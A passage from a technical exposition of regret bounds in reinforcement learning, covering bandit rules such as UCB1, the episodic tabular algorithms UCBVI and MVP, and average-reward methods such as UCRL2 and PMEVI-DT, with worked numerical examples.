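| Explore with 208 patients per treatment, then commit | the gap and the number of patients | at most 46 | at most 90 |
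| UCB1 | nothing | at most 461 | at most 553 |

The UCB1 figures are upper limits, and the rule may lose much less. In experiments with 100,000 plays, Auer and colleagues found that a variant with narrower margins did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every case, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. They also tested random exploration that fades in proportion to 1/n, which is guaranteed logarithmic regret if a lower limit on the gap is known. It usually did best when well tuned, but its performance fell off quickly when poorly tuned.

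### What the growth rates mean

Constant exploration has linear regret, so ten times as many patients means ten times the loss. UCB1's regret bound is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in patients adds the same amount to the bound, here about 92 lost cures.

Lai and Robbins proved that if a rule does well on every task, its regret must grow at least logarithmically. A rule that hardly ever tried the 40% treatment would collect almost the same data if that treatment cured 61%, and it would then give nearly everyone the wrong one. To avoid this, it must keep testing the apparently worse treatment, on about (ln n)/D patients out of n, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data from one distribution rule out another. For cure rates of 40% and 60%, D is about 0.081, so regret must eventually grow at least as fast as 2.5 ln n. UCB1's bound grows like 40 ln n,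 about 16 times as fast. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that achieve the best possible constant in the limit.

Square-root bounds come from letting the gap Δ vary. UCB1's bound contains 1/Δ, so it grows as the treatments become more alike. But the doctor can lose at most nΔ cures, and this limit shrinks as the treatments become more alike. The two limits meet near Δ = √(8 ln n / n). For 100,000 patients, that is a gap of about 0.03 and a loss of about 3,000 cures. The limit on regret is lower on either side of this point, because larger gaps are easier to detect and missing a smaller gap loses fewer cures. UCB1's regret is therefore at most roughly √(8n ln n) for any gap. Its regret grows logarithmically on any fixed task, but its bound grows at close to a square-root rate when the worst gap is chosen again for each n.

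### Turning low regret into a good policy

A regret bound also helps someone who wants to keep a single policy. Jamieson's method saves the policy from each of K episodes and picks one uniformly at random. The chosen policy's expected shortfall is the average of the expected shortfalls across episodes, E[R(K)]/K. If the expected regret is at most C√K, this average is at most C/√K, so K = C²/ε² episodes are enough to bring it down to ε. With C = 2 and ε = 0.05, the learner can stop after 1,600 episodes.

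A regret bound guarantees little about any particular episode, so the latest policy may be a poor one to keep. If learner C stops at episode 1,024, its latest policy has a shortfall of 0.5, while a policy picked at random from all the episodes so far has an expected shortfall of about 0.005.

A random pick can still have a larger shortfall than average, but by Markov's inequality, the chance that its shortfall exceeds twice the bound on the average shortfall is at most one half. With seven independent runs, the chance that at least one pick is within that limit is over 99%. Jamieson then keeps the pick that performs best in tests.

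A stopping rule can use only what the user knows. For the 60% and 40% treatments, UCB1's bound divided by n drops below 0.01 after about 43,000 patients, but the doctor can't calculate this without knowing the gap. Jamieson's bound doesn't depend on the gap. With two arms and δ = 0.05, it guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.01 after about 3.1 million rounds. Just to find an arm within 0.01 of the best, again with 95% confidence, testing each arm 30,000 times is enough. Jamieson notes that the two approaches need a number of rounds of the same order, but here the constants differ by a factor of about 50.

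In tasks with several states, low regret can slow the search for the best policy even more. In Jamieson's example, from Wagenmaker and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a certain state with small probability p. The other gives no reward but always leads there. A low-regret learner mostly takes the first action, so it needs about 1/p times as many episodes to learn what to do in the rare state. If p is 0.01 and the wrong action there loses 0.1, not knowing the right one loses 0.001 per episode on average, while each deliberate visit gives up about 1. Putting off those visits makes sense when the reward in every episode matters, but in a simulator they use only computing time.

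### "Regret-free" is a promise about the limit

Being regret-free guarantees no more about early performance than convergence does. Robbins's rule is regret-free, but the theorem does not give a time by which its average loss becomes small.

The 99% agent that Kaelbling and colleagues would often prefer isn't regret-free. If the optimum is 1, it loses 0.01 per episode forever. A learner that loses 0.5 per episode for 100,000 episodes and is optimal afterwards is regret-free, but it loses 50,000 in total. The 99% agent takes five million episodes to lose that much, so it is the better choice for anyone with fewer episodes than that.

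A growth rate is more informative, but it leaves out the constant. Lai and Robbins identified the best constant, but their result also holds only in the limit. Auer and colleagues presented their theorem as an advance on such results because it holds after any number of plays, with every constant written out. Only a bound like this limits the transient loss, and it may still be too loose to help at first. With a gap of 0.2, UCB1's bound is higher than 0.2n, the regret from giving all n patients the worse treatment, until about patient 1,460.

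## Regret bounds for tabular tasks that restart

UCB1's regret bound covers a task with a single state, where each reward is direct evidence about the action that produced it. In a task with several states, an action's value also depends on where it leads, and how much the learner earns there depends on how well it plays afterwards. A new learner that presses the right first button on the combination lock nearly always presses a wrong one later in the episode, so it gets no sign that the first was right. Random exploration is far too slow to solve this problem, since pressing buttons at random on a ten-stage lock with ten buttons earns a reward about once in ten billion episodes.

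*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) extended optimism to such tasks. The regret of its algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), grows with the square root of the number of episodes and only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. Many later algorithms are variants of UCBVI.

### How UCBVI chooses its actions

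Jamieson teaches a version that keeps separate statistics for each step of the episode. Before every episode, the learner does the following.

1. For each state s, action a and step h, it counts the past episodes in which it took a in s at step h. Call this number n. It also counts how many of those visits led to each next state.
2. It divides these counts by n to estimate the transition probabilities.
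3. It computes an exploration bonus, b = H √(ln(2KHSA/δ) / (2n)), where K is the planned number of episodes and δ the allowed probability of failure.
4. It works backwards from the last step, a procedure called backward induction. After the last step every state has value 0. At step h, the score of an action is its reward, plus the average of the next states' values under the estimated probabilities, plus b. If this exceeds H, the score is H. The value of a state is the highest score among its actions.
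5. It plays the episode, taking the highest-scoring action at every step.

For a task the size of the three-stage lock (S = 4, A = 10, H = 3), with K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 20. The bonus is 0.95 after 100 visits and 0.095 after 10,000, so a hundred times as many visits reduce it by a factor of ten.

Suppose that an action at step 2 gives no immediate reward. In 100 tries, it led 60 times to a state with value 1 and 40 times to a state with value 0.2. Its score is 0.6 + 0.08 + 0.95 = 1.63, where 0.95 is the bonus. If the proportions and values are the same after 10,000 tries, the score is about 0.77. An action that the learner has never tried in that state scores 3, the maximum, so the learner tries it first. UCBVI needs no random actions because the bonus already raises the scores of the actions the learner knows least about.

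Azar and colleagues assume that transition probabilities are the same at every step, so their learner pools its data across steps. They also assume that the learner knows the rewards, though they say unknown rewards would pose no real difficulty. The simpler of their two bonuses is 7HL/√n, where L = ln(5SAT/δ) and T = KH is the total number of steps. On the same small task, this bonus is 44 after 100 visits and 4.4 after 10,000. No policy can earn more than 3 in an episode, so an action's score stays at its maximum until the learner has tried it about 21,400 times. Such constants don't affect the growth rate, but a learner that used them would explore for a very long time.

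Planning for one episode takes only about as much computation as solving an MDP with known probabilities, and the learner can reduce the total by waiting to replan until its counts have grown enough.

### Why the shortfalls add up to a square root

The proof begins by showing that the scores are optimistic. Write PV for the average of a value function V over the true next states, and P̂V for the average under the estimated probabilities. Let V* be the true optimal value and V̂ the learner's value. If V̂ is at least V* at step h + 1, then at step h

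Q* = r + PV* ≤ r + P̂V* + b ≤ r + P̂V̂ + b.

The first inequality holds because the bonus is larger than the error in the estimated average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error because V* is a fixed function with values between 0 and H. The logarithm in the bonus is large enough for the bound to hold for every state, action, step and episode at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The second inequality follows from the assumption about step h + 1. Both values are 0 after the last step, so the induction starts there and works back to the first step.

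Because V̂ is optimistic, an episode's shortfall is at most V̂ minus the value of the policy played, which is the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy. At each step, only the bonus and the error in the estimated transitions, (P̂ − P)V̂, can contribute to this overestimate, so the shortfall is at most their expected sum over the episode. A large shortfall is possible only if the policy is likely to pass through pairs the learner has rarely visited, and each visit to such a pair shrinks its bonus.

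Suppose for now that the transition errors are no larger than the bonuses. The total regret is then at most a constant times the sum of all the bonuses met in K episodes. If the learner visits one pair m times, the terms 1/√n add up to at most 2√m. At any one step, S × A pairs share K visits, and the sum is largest when they share them equally:

SA × 2√(K/(SA)) = 2√(SAK).

With 40 pairs and 100,000 episodes, each pair gets 2,500 visits and contributes at most 100, so the total is at most 4,000. If the terms never shrank, the total would be 100,000. Multiplying by H for the number of steps and again by H for the size of the bonus gives a regret of H²√(SAK), up to logarithms.

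### Saving a factor in S and another in H

The assumption about transition errors takes more work to justify, because the learner computes V̂ from the same data as P̂. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen before the data arrive, but V̂ may be high in the states whose probabilities the learner has overestimated.

A safe remedy is to make the margin cover every possible value function at once. The error is linear in V, so it is largest for functions that take only the values 0 and H, and there are 2^S of these. Allowing for all of them adds about S ln 2 to the logarithm, which makes the margin about √S times larger. The regret bound becomes H²S√(AK). Azar and colleagues explain that the bound for UCRL2, an earlier optimistic algorithm, has an extra factor of √S for this reason.

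They avoid it by splitting V̂ into V* and the difference V̂ − V*. The first part is a fixed function, so the ordinary margin covers it. For the second part, Jamieson's version of the proof shows that the error is at most

2H²S·(log factor)/n + (1/H) P(V̂ − V*).

The term with 1/n adds little in the long run, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m grows only like ln m. The other term increases the overestimate carried back from the next step by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H, and over H steps these factors multiply to less than e, about 2.72. The leading term is now H²√(SAK), which for 100 states is ten times smaller than before. The bound also gains a term of about H³S²A that grows only logarithmically with K. The leading term shrinks because the learner needs only one number for each action, the average value of the next state, which is easier to estimate than S separate probabilities.

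The saving in H comes from a better use of variance. A bonus proportional to H treats the next state's value as if it could vary between 0 and H at every step, but a large variance at one step limits how large the variance can be at the others. On the unreliable lock, the chance of success under the best policy is 0.729 at the start, 0.81 after one successful press and 0.9 after two. The three presses contribute variances of 0.059, 0.066 and 0.073, each weighted by the chance of reaching that press. These add up to 0.198, the variance of the episode's total reward, 0.729 × 0.271.

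This is an instance of the law of total variance. An episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². The variances at the H steps therefore add up to at most H², an average of at most H per step, whereas the cruder argument bounds each step's variance by about H². With bonuses proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value, the regret bound falls by a factor of √H, to √(H³SAK).

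The variance of V* is unknown, so the second UCBVI bonus uses the variance of V̂ under the estimated probabilities. An optimistic value function can vary less from state to state than the true one, which would make the bonus too small. Azar and colleagues add a correction to compensate.

### The bound, the hardest tasks and the initial period

For UCBVI with the variance-based bonus, Azar and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

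R(K) ≤ 30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² + 4√(H³KL).

In terms of the number of steps T, this is

Õ(√(HSAT) + H²S²A + H√T).

The last term is no larger than the first if SA ≥ H. The middle term barely grows, but the first overtakes it only when T reaches about H³S³A. Researchers call the period before this the burn-in. Doubling the number of states makes it eight times as long. This threshold omits a factor of about 7,000, which comes from the constants 30 and 2500, and a further factor of L².

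No algorithm can improve the leading term by more than logarithmic factors on the hardest tasks. One such task is built from bandits. Each episode begins in one of S states at random. The first action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Later actions have no effect. In each starting state, one action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others do so with probability 1/2.

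Each starting state is then a bandit with A arms and a reward of about H. Over K episodes, the learner can try each action in each state about K/(SA) times, and it needs about 1/ε² tries to detect a difference of ε. If ε is about √(SA/K), the learner can't reliably find the better action, so it loses about εH in a fixed share of the K episodes. The total loss is about H√(SAK), which equals √(HSAT). Azar and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that the true limit was higher, at H√(SAT), but UCBVI's bound rules that out for long runs.

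### One bound in four notations

Papers state the same limit in different forms. Some count steps and others count episodes. Some also let the transition probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next, so the learner can't pool data across steps and in effect faces HS states instead of S, which multiplies the limit by √H.

| The lower bound, up to constants | Counting steps (T = KH) | Counting episodes (K) |
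|---|---|---|
| Same transitions at every step | √(HSAT) | √(H²SAK) |
| Transitions vary by step | √(H²SAT) | √(H³SAK) |

Azar and colleagues use the top left form. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the bottom left one, and Jamieson's lecture the bottom right. The meaning of T also varies. In *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026), T is the number of episodes, and H√(SAT) is the best possible rate. In Azar and colleagues' notation, T is the number of steps, and H√(SAT) is the bound for the simpler UCBVI bonus, a factor of √H worse than the best possible bound.

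Regret bounds also depend on the reward scale. All the bounds here allow a total reward of up to H per episode. Scaling rewards so that the total is at most 1 makes the bounds smaller by a factor of H without improving the learner.

### Doing without a model, and doing without the initial period

UCBVI estimates the probability of every transition, which takes up to S²AH numbers if it keeps separate statistics for each step. Jin and colleagues (2018) instead added exploration bonuses to Q-learning, which is called model-free because it stores only the SAH action values and no transition probabilities. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps, Q-learning stores 10,000 numbers, while UCBVI stores up to a million. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) gives the regret of Jin and colleagues' algorithm as Õ(√(H³SAT)), a factor of √H above the lower bound.

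Later model-free methods closed this gap, but the early ones needed an enormous burn-in. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) list one that reaches the optimal rate only after S⁶A⁴H²⁷ episodes. For a ten-step task, H²⁷ alone is 10²⁷. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduced the burn-in's dependence on S and A to the product SA, but the power of H remained high.

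The table below lists the main results in one notation, omitting logarithms. Transitions vary by step, and K is the number of episodes. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the leading term dominates.

| Algorithm | Stores a model? | Regret bound | Episodes before the optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (Azar and colleagues, 2017) | yes | √(H³SAK) + H³S²A | H³S³A |
| Q-learning with bonuses (Jin and colleagues, 2018) | no | √(H⁴SAK), leading term only | never reaches it |
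| EULER (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) | yes | √(H³SAK) + H³S^1.5·A(√S + √H) | H³S²A(S + H) |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage (2021) | no | √(H³SAK) + H⁶SA | H⁹SA |
| Modified MVP (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) | yes | the smaller of √(H³SAK) and HK | 1 |
| Lower bound | – | the smaller of √(H³SAK) and HK | – |

EULER has the same worst-case rate as UCBVI, but it does better on easier tasks, such as those whose total reward per episode is at most 1. (Zhang and colleagues print a shorter burn-in for EULER, with √S + √H in place of S + H, but the regret bound they list implies the longer one.) The 2021 model-free method has a shorter burn-in than UCBVI only when S exceeds H³, which for a ten-step task means more than 1,000 states.

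HK appears in the last two rows because no learner can lose more than H per episode. It is the smaller of the two expressions until K reaches SAH. Before that, the learner has had less than one episode per table entry, and on the hardest tasks every algorithm loses at least a fixed fraction of the available reward.

Older model-based proofs gave sharp guarantees only after a burn-in, when the sample size was well above S², because the model has about S² entries for each action and step. Zhang and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the proof. Their version of Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) replans only when the count for some state, action and step reaches a power of two, and it then estimates that transition from the most recent half of the data. In a million episodes, each estimate changes at most about 20 times. The learner's value function can therefore depend on the data in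 far fewer ways, and the proof can allow for all of them without the extra dependence on S in older proofs.

The result establishes how the best achievable regret grows with S, A, H and K, up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. The full bound is a constant times √(H³SAK·ℓ⁵), where ℓ = ln(SAHK/δ). Ignoring the constant, this is smaller than the trivial bound HK only when K exceeds SAH·ℓ⁵. With ℓ = 20, K must exceed 3.2 million episodes for each of the table's SAH entries.

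### Removing the logarithms

Nobody had matched the lower bound without extra logarithms until October 2026, when Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, proved an expected regret of

O(√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)²).

They also worked out the logarithmic factors that Õ hides. For expected regret, the leading term of UCBVI's bound has an extra factor of log K, modified MVP's has (log K)^2.5, and EULER's has (log K)³. At a million episodes, these factors are about 14, 710 and 2,600. They measure how loose the theorems are and don't show which algorithm performs best.

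The extra factor comes from UCBVI's bonus, which contains the logarithm of K/δ at every visit, even when the learner already has plenty of data. Zamir and colleagues borrow an idea from MOSS, a bandit algorithm, and make the logarithm shrink as visits accumulate. If we ignore the variance, which also enters their formula, the new logarithm after n visits is ln(B/n) or 1, whichever is larger, where B = HK/(SA). In the small task above, B is 7,500, so the new logarithm is about 4.3 after 100 visits and 1 after 10,000, while UCBVI's stays at 20.

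With smaller bonuses, the learner's value estimates are sometimes too low, so the usual proof fails. Zamir and colleagues show that if the estimates are only slightly too low at the next step, they are also only slightly too low at the current step. They then bound the average effect of these errors. They credit two ChatGPT models with helping to refine some arguments, including the steps that removed factors of log H and log S.

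This closes the gap in theory, but only for runs that are long compared with a polynomial in H, S and A. The new bonus has a second part, 4096H²S·L/n, where L is another logarithm. In the small task with 100,000 episodes, this second part stays above 3 until a pair has had about 2.7 million visits at one step, so every score would stay at its maximum for the whole run and the learner would learn nothing. Zamir and colleagues say that the constants could probably be much smaller.

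### Changing rewards, private data and discounting

Two papers from November 2026 extend the theory to harder settings. In one, by Li and Tsuchiya, the losses may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and the comparator is the best single policy in hindsight. The best previous regret bounds were HS√(AT) and √(H⁵SAT), where T is the number of episodes. Li and Tsuchiya prove a bound of H√(SAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm adjusts how often its policy visits each state-action pair and gradually incorporates each observed loss into later decisions.

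Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, considers a learner that never sees its users' data. Each user follows the policy for one episode and returns a randomised message. A smaller privacy parameter ε means the message can reveal less. For small ε and transitions that are the same at every step, Richard proves a lower bound on regret of HS√(AK)/ε. The lower bound without privacy is H√(SAK), so privacy raises it by a factor of about √S/ε, or 100 with 100 states and ε = 0.1. Richard's algorithm, a variant of UCBVI, has an upper bound that exceeds the private lower bound by a factor of HS.

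In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, He, Zhou and Gu (2020) prove upper and lower regret bounds for discounted tasks that match at √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. They warn that low regret in this setting doesn't ensure a good policy, because a learner that never restarts can get stuck in bad states.

### When regret grows only logarithmically

The square-root bounds hold for the worst task of a given size. In *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019) prove that an algorithm can keep regret to logarithmic growth on a fixed task with several states, as UCB1 does on a bandit. Earlier logarithmic bounds for MDPs held only after a very long time, or depended on how hard it is to travel between states.

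A bandit learner drops a bad arm once it has enough data on that arm, but a learner in an MDP may keep taking a bad action even with enough data on it, because it still overestimates the states that the action leads to. Simchowitz and Jamieson handle this with a method they call clipping. An action's gap Δ is the value lost by taking it once and playing optimally afterwards. An optimistic learner takes a bad action only if the action's score is too high by at least Δ. Part of this excess comes from the current step and the rest from later steps. If the current step contributes less than Δ/(4H), the later steps must account for nearly all of the excess. The proof can then count the current step's contribution as zero and multiply the later contributions by about 1 + 1/H to compensate. Over H steps, these factors again multiply to a constant.

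Only contributions above Δ/(4H) now matter. A bonus of H√(ℓ/n), where ℓ is the logarithmic factor, falls below that level after 16H⁴ℓ/Δ² visits. The bonuses until then sum to at most 8H³ℓ/Δ. Up to a constant, the main term of the regret bound is the sum of H³ℓ/Δ over all suboptimal pairs, which grows only like log K.

If all the gaps are about the same size, this term is smaller than the square-root bound once K exceeds roughly H⁴SA/Δ², ignoring constants and logarithms. For the small task above, that is about 320,000 episodes if the gaps are 0.1 and 32 million if they are 0.01. Simchowitz and Jamieson's algorithm, StrongEuler, satisfies both bounds, so a user doesn't have to know which is smaller. Their theorem can also combine the two arguments, using the square-root one for pairs with small gaps and the logarithmic one for the rest. Their analysis didn't extend to Q-learning, but *Q-Learning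 with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) has since provided bounds for it.

Regret bounds can also be smaller when a task is less random. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) describes bounds that grow with √(Var·K), where Var measures how random the task is. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the form √(HSAK·Var) + H²SA for modified MVP. On a fully deterministic task, such as the reliable lock, Var is zero, so only the second term remains, and it grows at most logarithmically with K. Gap-based bounds grow more slowly than √K even on a random task.

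Some logarithmic growth in regret is unavoidable. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that for any choice of gaps up to H/8, there is a task on which every algorithm with reliably sublinear regret must eventually incur regret of about H²/Δ × log T for each suboptimal state-action pair in the first step. They left open whether the H³ in their upper bound could be reduced to H². *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the expected regret must include a log K factor in a broader class of tasks, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features. Some high-probability bounds for that class contain log(1/δ) but no log K. Making δ small enough to bound the expected regret typically brings the log K back.

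Optimism can increase regret on tasks with uneven gaps. Simchowitz and Jamieson's theorem has a further term, typically about S/Δ_min times H³ and a logarithm, where Δ_min is the smallest gap in the task. They construct a two-step task with two actions in which one state has a tiny gap and every other gap is at least 1/2. The inverse gaps add up to roughly S + 1/Δ_min, which is about 1,100 for 100 states and a smallest gap of 0.001. The optimistic algorithms available in 2019 over-explore this task, so their regret is instead proportional to S/Δ_min, which is 100,000 for the same values.

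## Regret bounds for a single run without restarts

A reset at the end of each episode limits how much reward a learner can lose from a wrong action. On the combination lock, a learner that presses a wrong button loses at most the reward from the rest of that episode. A program that runs a warehouse or a power plant has one long run with no resets, so if it enters a poor state, it has to get out through its own actions.

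Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended regret bounds to such tasks. They score a policy by its long-run average reward,

ρ = lim (1/T) E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T] as T → ∞,

and write ρ* for the highest average that any policy achieves. The learner's regret after T steps is

R(T) = Tρ* − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T).

The benchmark is what an optimal policy would earn on its own path. Some work on discounted tasks instead compares the learner with an optimal policy starting from each state the learner visits, so the regret doesn't include the loss from having reached a poor state. Jaksch and colleagues give an extreme example with a discount factor of 0, where a policy that always takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards.

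### The way back from a bad state

The difficulty of a task without resets depends on how long it takes to move between states. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step while running and 0 while idle. A running machine stops with probability 0.01 at each step, whatever the learner does. When the machine is idle, the learner can press one of ten buttons. Nine restart it with probability 0.01, and one with probability 0.015. The machine runs half the time if the learner uses any of the nine, and 60% of the time with the better button, so the optimal average reward per step, ρ*, is 0.6.

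The diameter D is the expected number of steps the learner needs to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, by the fastest route. Going from idle to running takes about 67 steps on average with the better button, and going from running to idle takes 100, so D is 100.

The bias of a state is the total reward an optimal policy gains or loses, relative to its long-run average, by starting there. The span of the bias, written sp, is the largest bias minus the smallest. A policy that starts idle waits about 67 steps and forgoes an average reward of 0.6 at each, so the span is 40.

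The span never exceeds the diameter D, because the learner can travel from the worst state to the best one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 per step on the way. But the span can be far smaller. Suppose an eleventh button puts the idle machine into a maintenance mode with probability 0.0001, and the machine returns to idle one step later. Reaching this mode from the running state takes about 10,100 steps on average, which is now the diameter. The span rises only to 40.6, because the mode is hard to enter but easy to leave.

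A learner that explores may land in a bad part of the MDP and need up to D steps to return, where D is the diameter. The diameter therefore replaces the horizon H in the regret rate. The best possible regret grows like √(HSAT) in episodic tasks and like √(DSAT) in a single run without restarts.

### Why the states must communicate

These bounds are useful only if D is finite, which means that the MDP is communicating, so that for any two states some policy leads from the first to the second. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives an example where this fails. The learner's first action sends it forever to a state that pays 1 per step or to one that pays 0, and it doesn't know which action leads where. Swapping the two actions gives a second task that looks identical at the start. Every learner has expected regret of about T/2 or more on at least one of the two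 tasks, because it can't go back and use what it learned.

Many papers allow a slightly larger class, called weakly communicating MDPs. These may also contain states that no policy can keep returning to, as long as the learner can travel between all the others. The diameter may then be infinite, but the span is still finite. Jaksch and colleagues' UCRL2 algorithm still fails when some states are unreachable, because it assumes the maximum reward in any state it has never seen and a small chance of getting there, which no amount of data can rule out. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that, in this larger class, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first suffering linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the size of the task.

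### How UCRL2 works

UCRL2 applies optimism to whole models. It divides the run into phases and keeps one policy throughout each. Jaksch and colleagues call these phases episodes, although nothing resets between them. When a phase starts at step t, UCRL2 does the following.

1. For each state-action pair, it takes the number of past visits n, the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state.
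2. It forms the set of plausible MDPs. In these, each mean reward lies within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ)/(2n)) of the observed average, and the transition probabilities for each pair differ from the observed frequencies by at most d = √(14S ln(2At/δ)/n) in total.
3. It finds a policy whose average reward in some plausible MDP is within 1/√t of the highest average that any policy achieves in any of them.
4. It follows this policy until it has visited some pair as often during the phase as in all the phases before it.

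Step 3 looks hard, since the set contains infinitely many MDPs. Jaksch and colleagues solve it with extended value iteration, which treats the choice of model as part of the choice of action. Every state starts with value u = 0. The algorithm then repeatedly replaces each state's value by

max over actions of [highest plausible reward + highest plausible average of u over next states].

To find the second term, the algorithm adds up to d/2 to the probability of the next state with the highest value and removes the same amount in total from the probabilities of the states with the lowest values. After enough rounds, all the values rise by nearly the same amount per round. That amount is the optimistic average reward, and the maximising actions form the policy.

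Suppose one of the nine ordinary buttons has restarted the idle machine 100 times in 10,000 tries. At step 100,000, with two states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, d is about 0.22, so UCRL2 treats the button as if it worked 12% of the time instead of 1%. The better button's true advantage is 0.005, and the added probability falls to that level only after more than six million tries.

The doubling rule in step 4 keeps the number of phases small. Each new policy may send the learner to a different part of the MDP, which can add up to D to the regret, so a learner that changed its policy at every step could spend most of its time travelling. The rule allows at most SA log₂(8T/(SA)) phases, or about 370 in the machine's first million steps.

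### Where the bound comes from

If the true MDP is in the plausible set, the optimistic average is at least ρ*, apart from the small error allowed in step 3. The regret is then at most the amount by which the optimistic average exceeds what the learner earns. In the optimistic model, that average equals the reward at a step plus the expected change in u. The excess therefore comes from errors in the rewards, errors in the transitions, and the expected change in u in the true MDP.

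The true changes in u nearly cancel within a phase, leaving only the difference between u at the start of the phase and u at the end. This difference is at most D, because the optimistic values of two states can't differ by more than the reward lost while travelling from one to the other. Over the whole run, these changes contribute at most D per phase, plus random noise of about D√T.

The transition errors contribute the most. Each visit adds at most D × d, and d shrinks like √(S/n). Summing 1/√n over all visits gives about √(SAT), as in the proof for UCBVI, so the total is about D × √S × √(SAT) = DS√(AT). With constants, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T above 1,

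R(T) ≤ 34DS√(AT ln(T/δ)).

The constants are so large that, for the machine with ten buttons, this bound stays above T, the most any learner could lose, for about the first 12 billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound on expected regret that grows only like D²S²A ln T / g, where g is the gap in average reward between the best policy and the next best.

### Closing the gap to the lower bound

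Jaksch and colleagues build their hardest tasks from two-state machines like the one above. The ordinary buttons work with probability 1/D and the better one with probability 1/D + ε. Detecting the difference takes about 1/(Dε²) tries. There are about SA buttons to test, so each gets about T/(SA) tries, and an advantage of about √(SA/(DT)) is too small to detect. Missing the better button adds about εD/4 to the regret per step, because each failure to restart the machine is followed by a long wait. Over T steps, the regret is therefore proportional to √(DSAT). For S and A of at least 10, and D and T large enough, Jaksch and colleagues prove that every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some task.

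Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCRL2's upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS), which is 100 when D and S are both 100. Researchers took well over a decade to remove this factor with a computationally efficient algorithm. Part of the solution was to replace the diameter with the span, because a remote, worthless state can increase the diameter but shouldn't make the task harder.

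| Algorithm | Regret in long runs, without logarithms | Must know a bound on the span? | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | yes |
| REGAL (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) | sp·S√(AT) | yes | no |
| SCAL (Fruit and colleagues, 2018) | sp·S√(AT) | yes | yes |
| EBF (2019) | √(sp·SAT) | yes | no |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | √(sp·SAT) | no | yes |
| Lower bound | √(sp·SAT) | – | – |

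Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, were the first to reach the optimal rate, with the algorithm EBF. It uses information in the order of events that earlier methods discarded. If the learner behaves well, the reward it collects on a trip between two states, minus ρ* for every step, estimates the difference in their biases. For the machine, trips from idle to running take about 67 steps and earn nothing, which gives the correct difference of 40. These estimates rule out many models that the transition counts alone would allow. But EBF has to search the remaining models for the best one, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

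*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) introduces PMEVI-DT, an algorithm that avoids the search. It estimates bias differences in a similar way but uses them inside extended value iteration. In each round, it limits how far the optimistic average over next states can exceed the observed one, then adjusts the values so that their differences stay within the estimated ranges. It runs in polynomial time and needs no advance knowledge of the span.

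The bound for PMEVI-DT has a second term, sp·S^2.5·A^1.5·T^0.45, which grows almost as fast as √T. The term with the optimal rate is the larger of the two only when T exceeds sp¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰. For the machine, with a span of 40, two states and ten actions, that is about 10⁴⁸ steps.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) makes this second term much smaller. Its algorithm, FOCUS, treats the run as a discounted task with γ = 1 − 1/T, adds variance-based bonuses as UCBVI does, and limits the range of its value estimates. If FOCUS is given a bound on the span, its extra term is about sp·S²A, or 1,600 for the machine, ignoring constants and logarithms. The regret is nearly constant if the task is deterministic.

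A version of the method that doesn't know the span has an extra term of about sp²S³A, or 128,000 for the machine. Zamir and colleagues prove that no algorithm without this knowledge can reduce the term below sp²SA, here 32,000. Such an algorithm has to check whether some state it has hardly visited is worth a very long journey, which knowing the span would let it rule out.

### Equal averages and unequal losses

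Regret includes every lost reward, but the average reward ρ is a limit, so a finite loss at the start doesn't change it. Even infinitely many mistakes can leave ρ unchanged.

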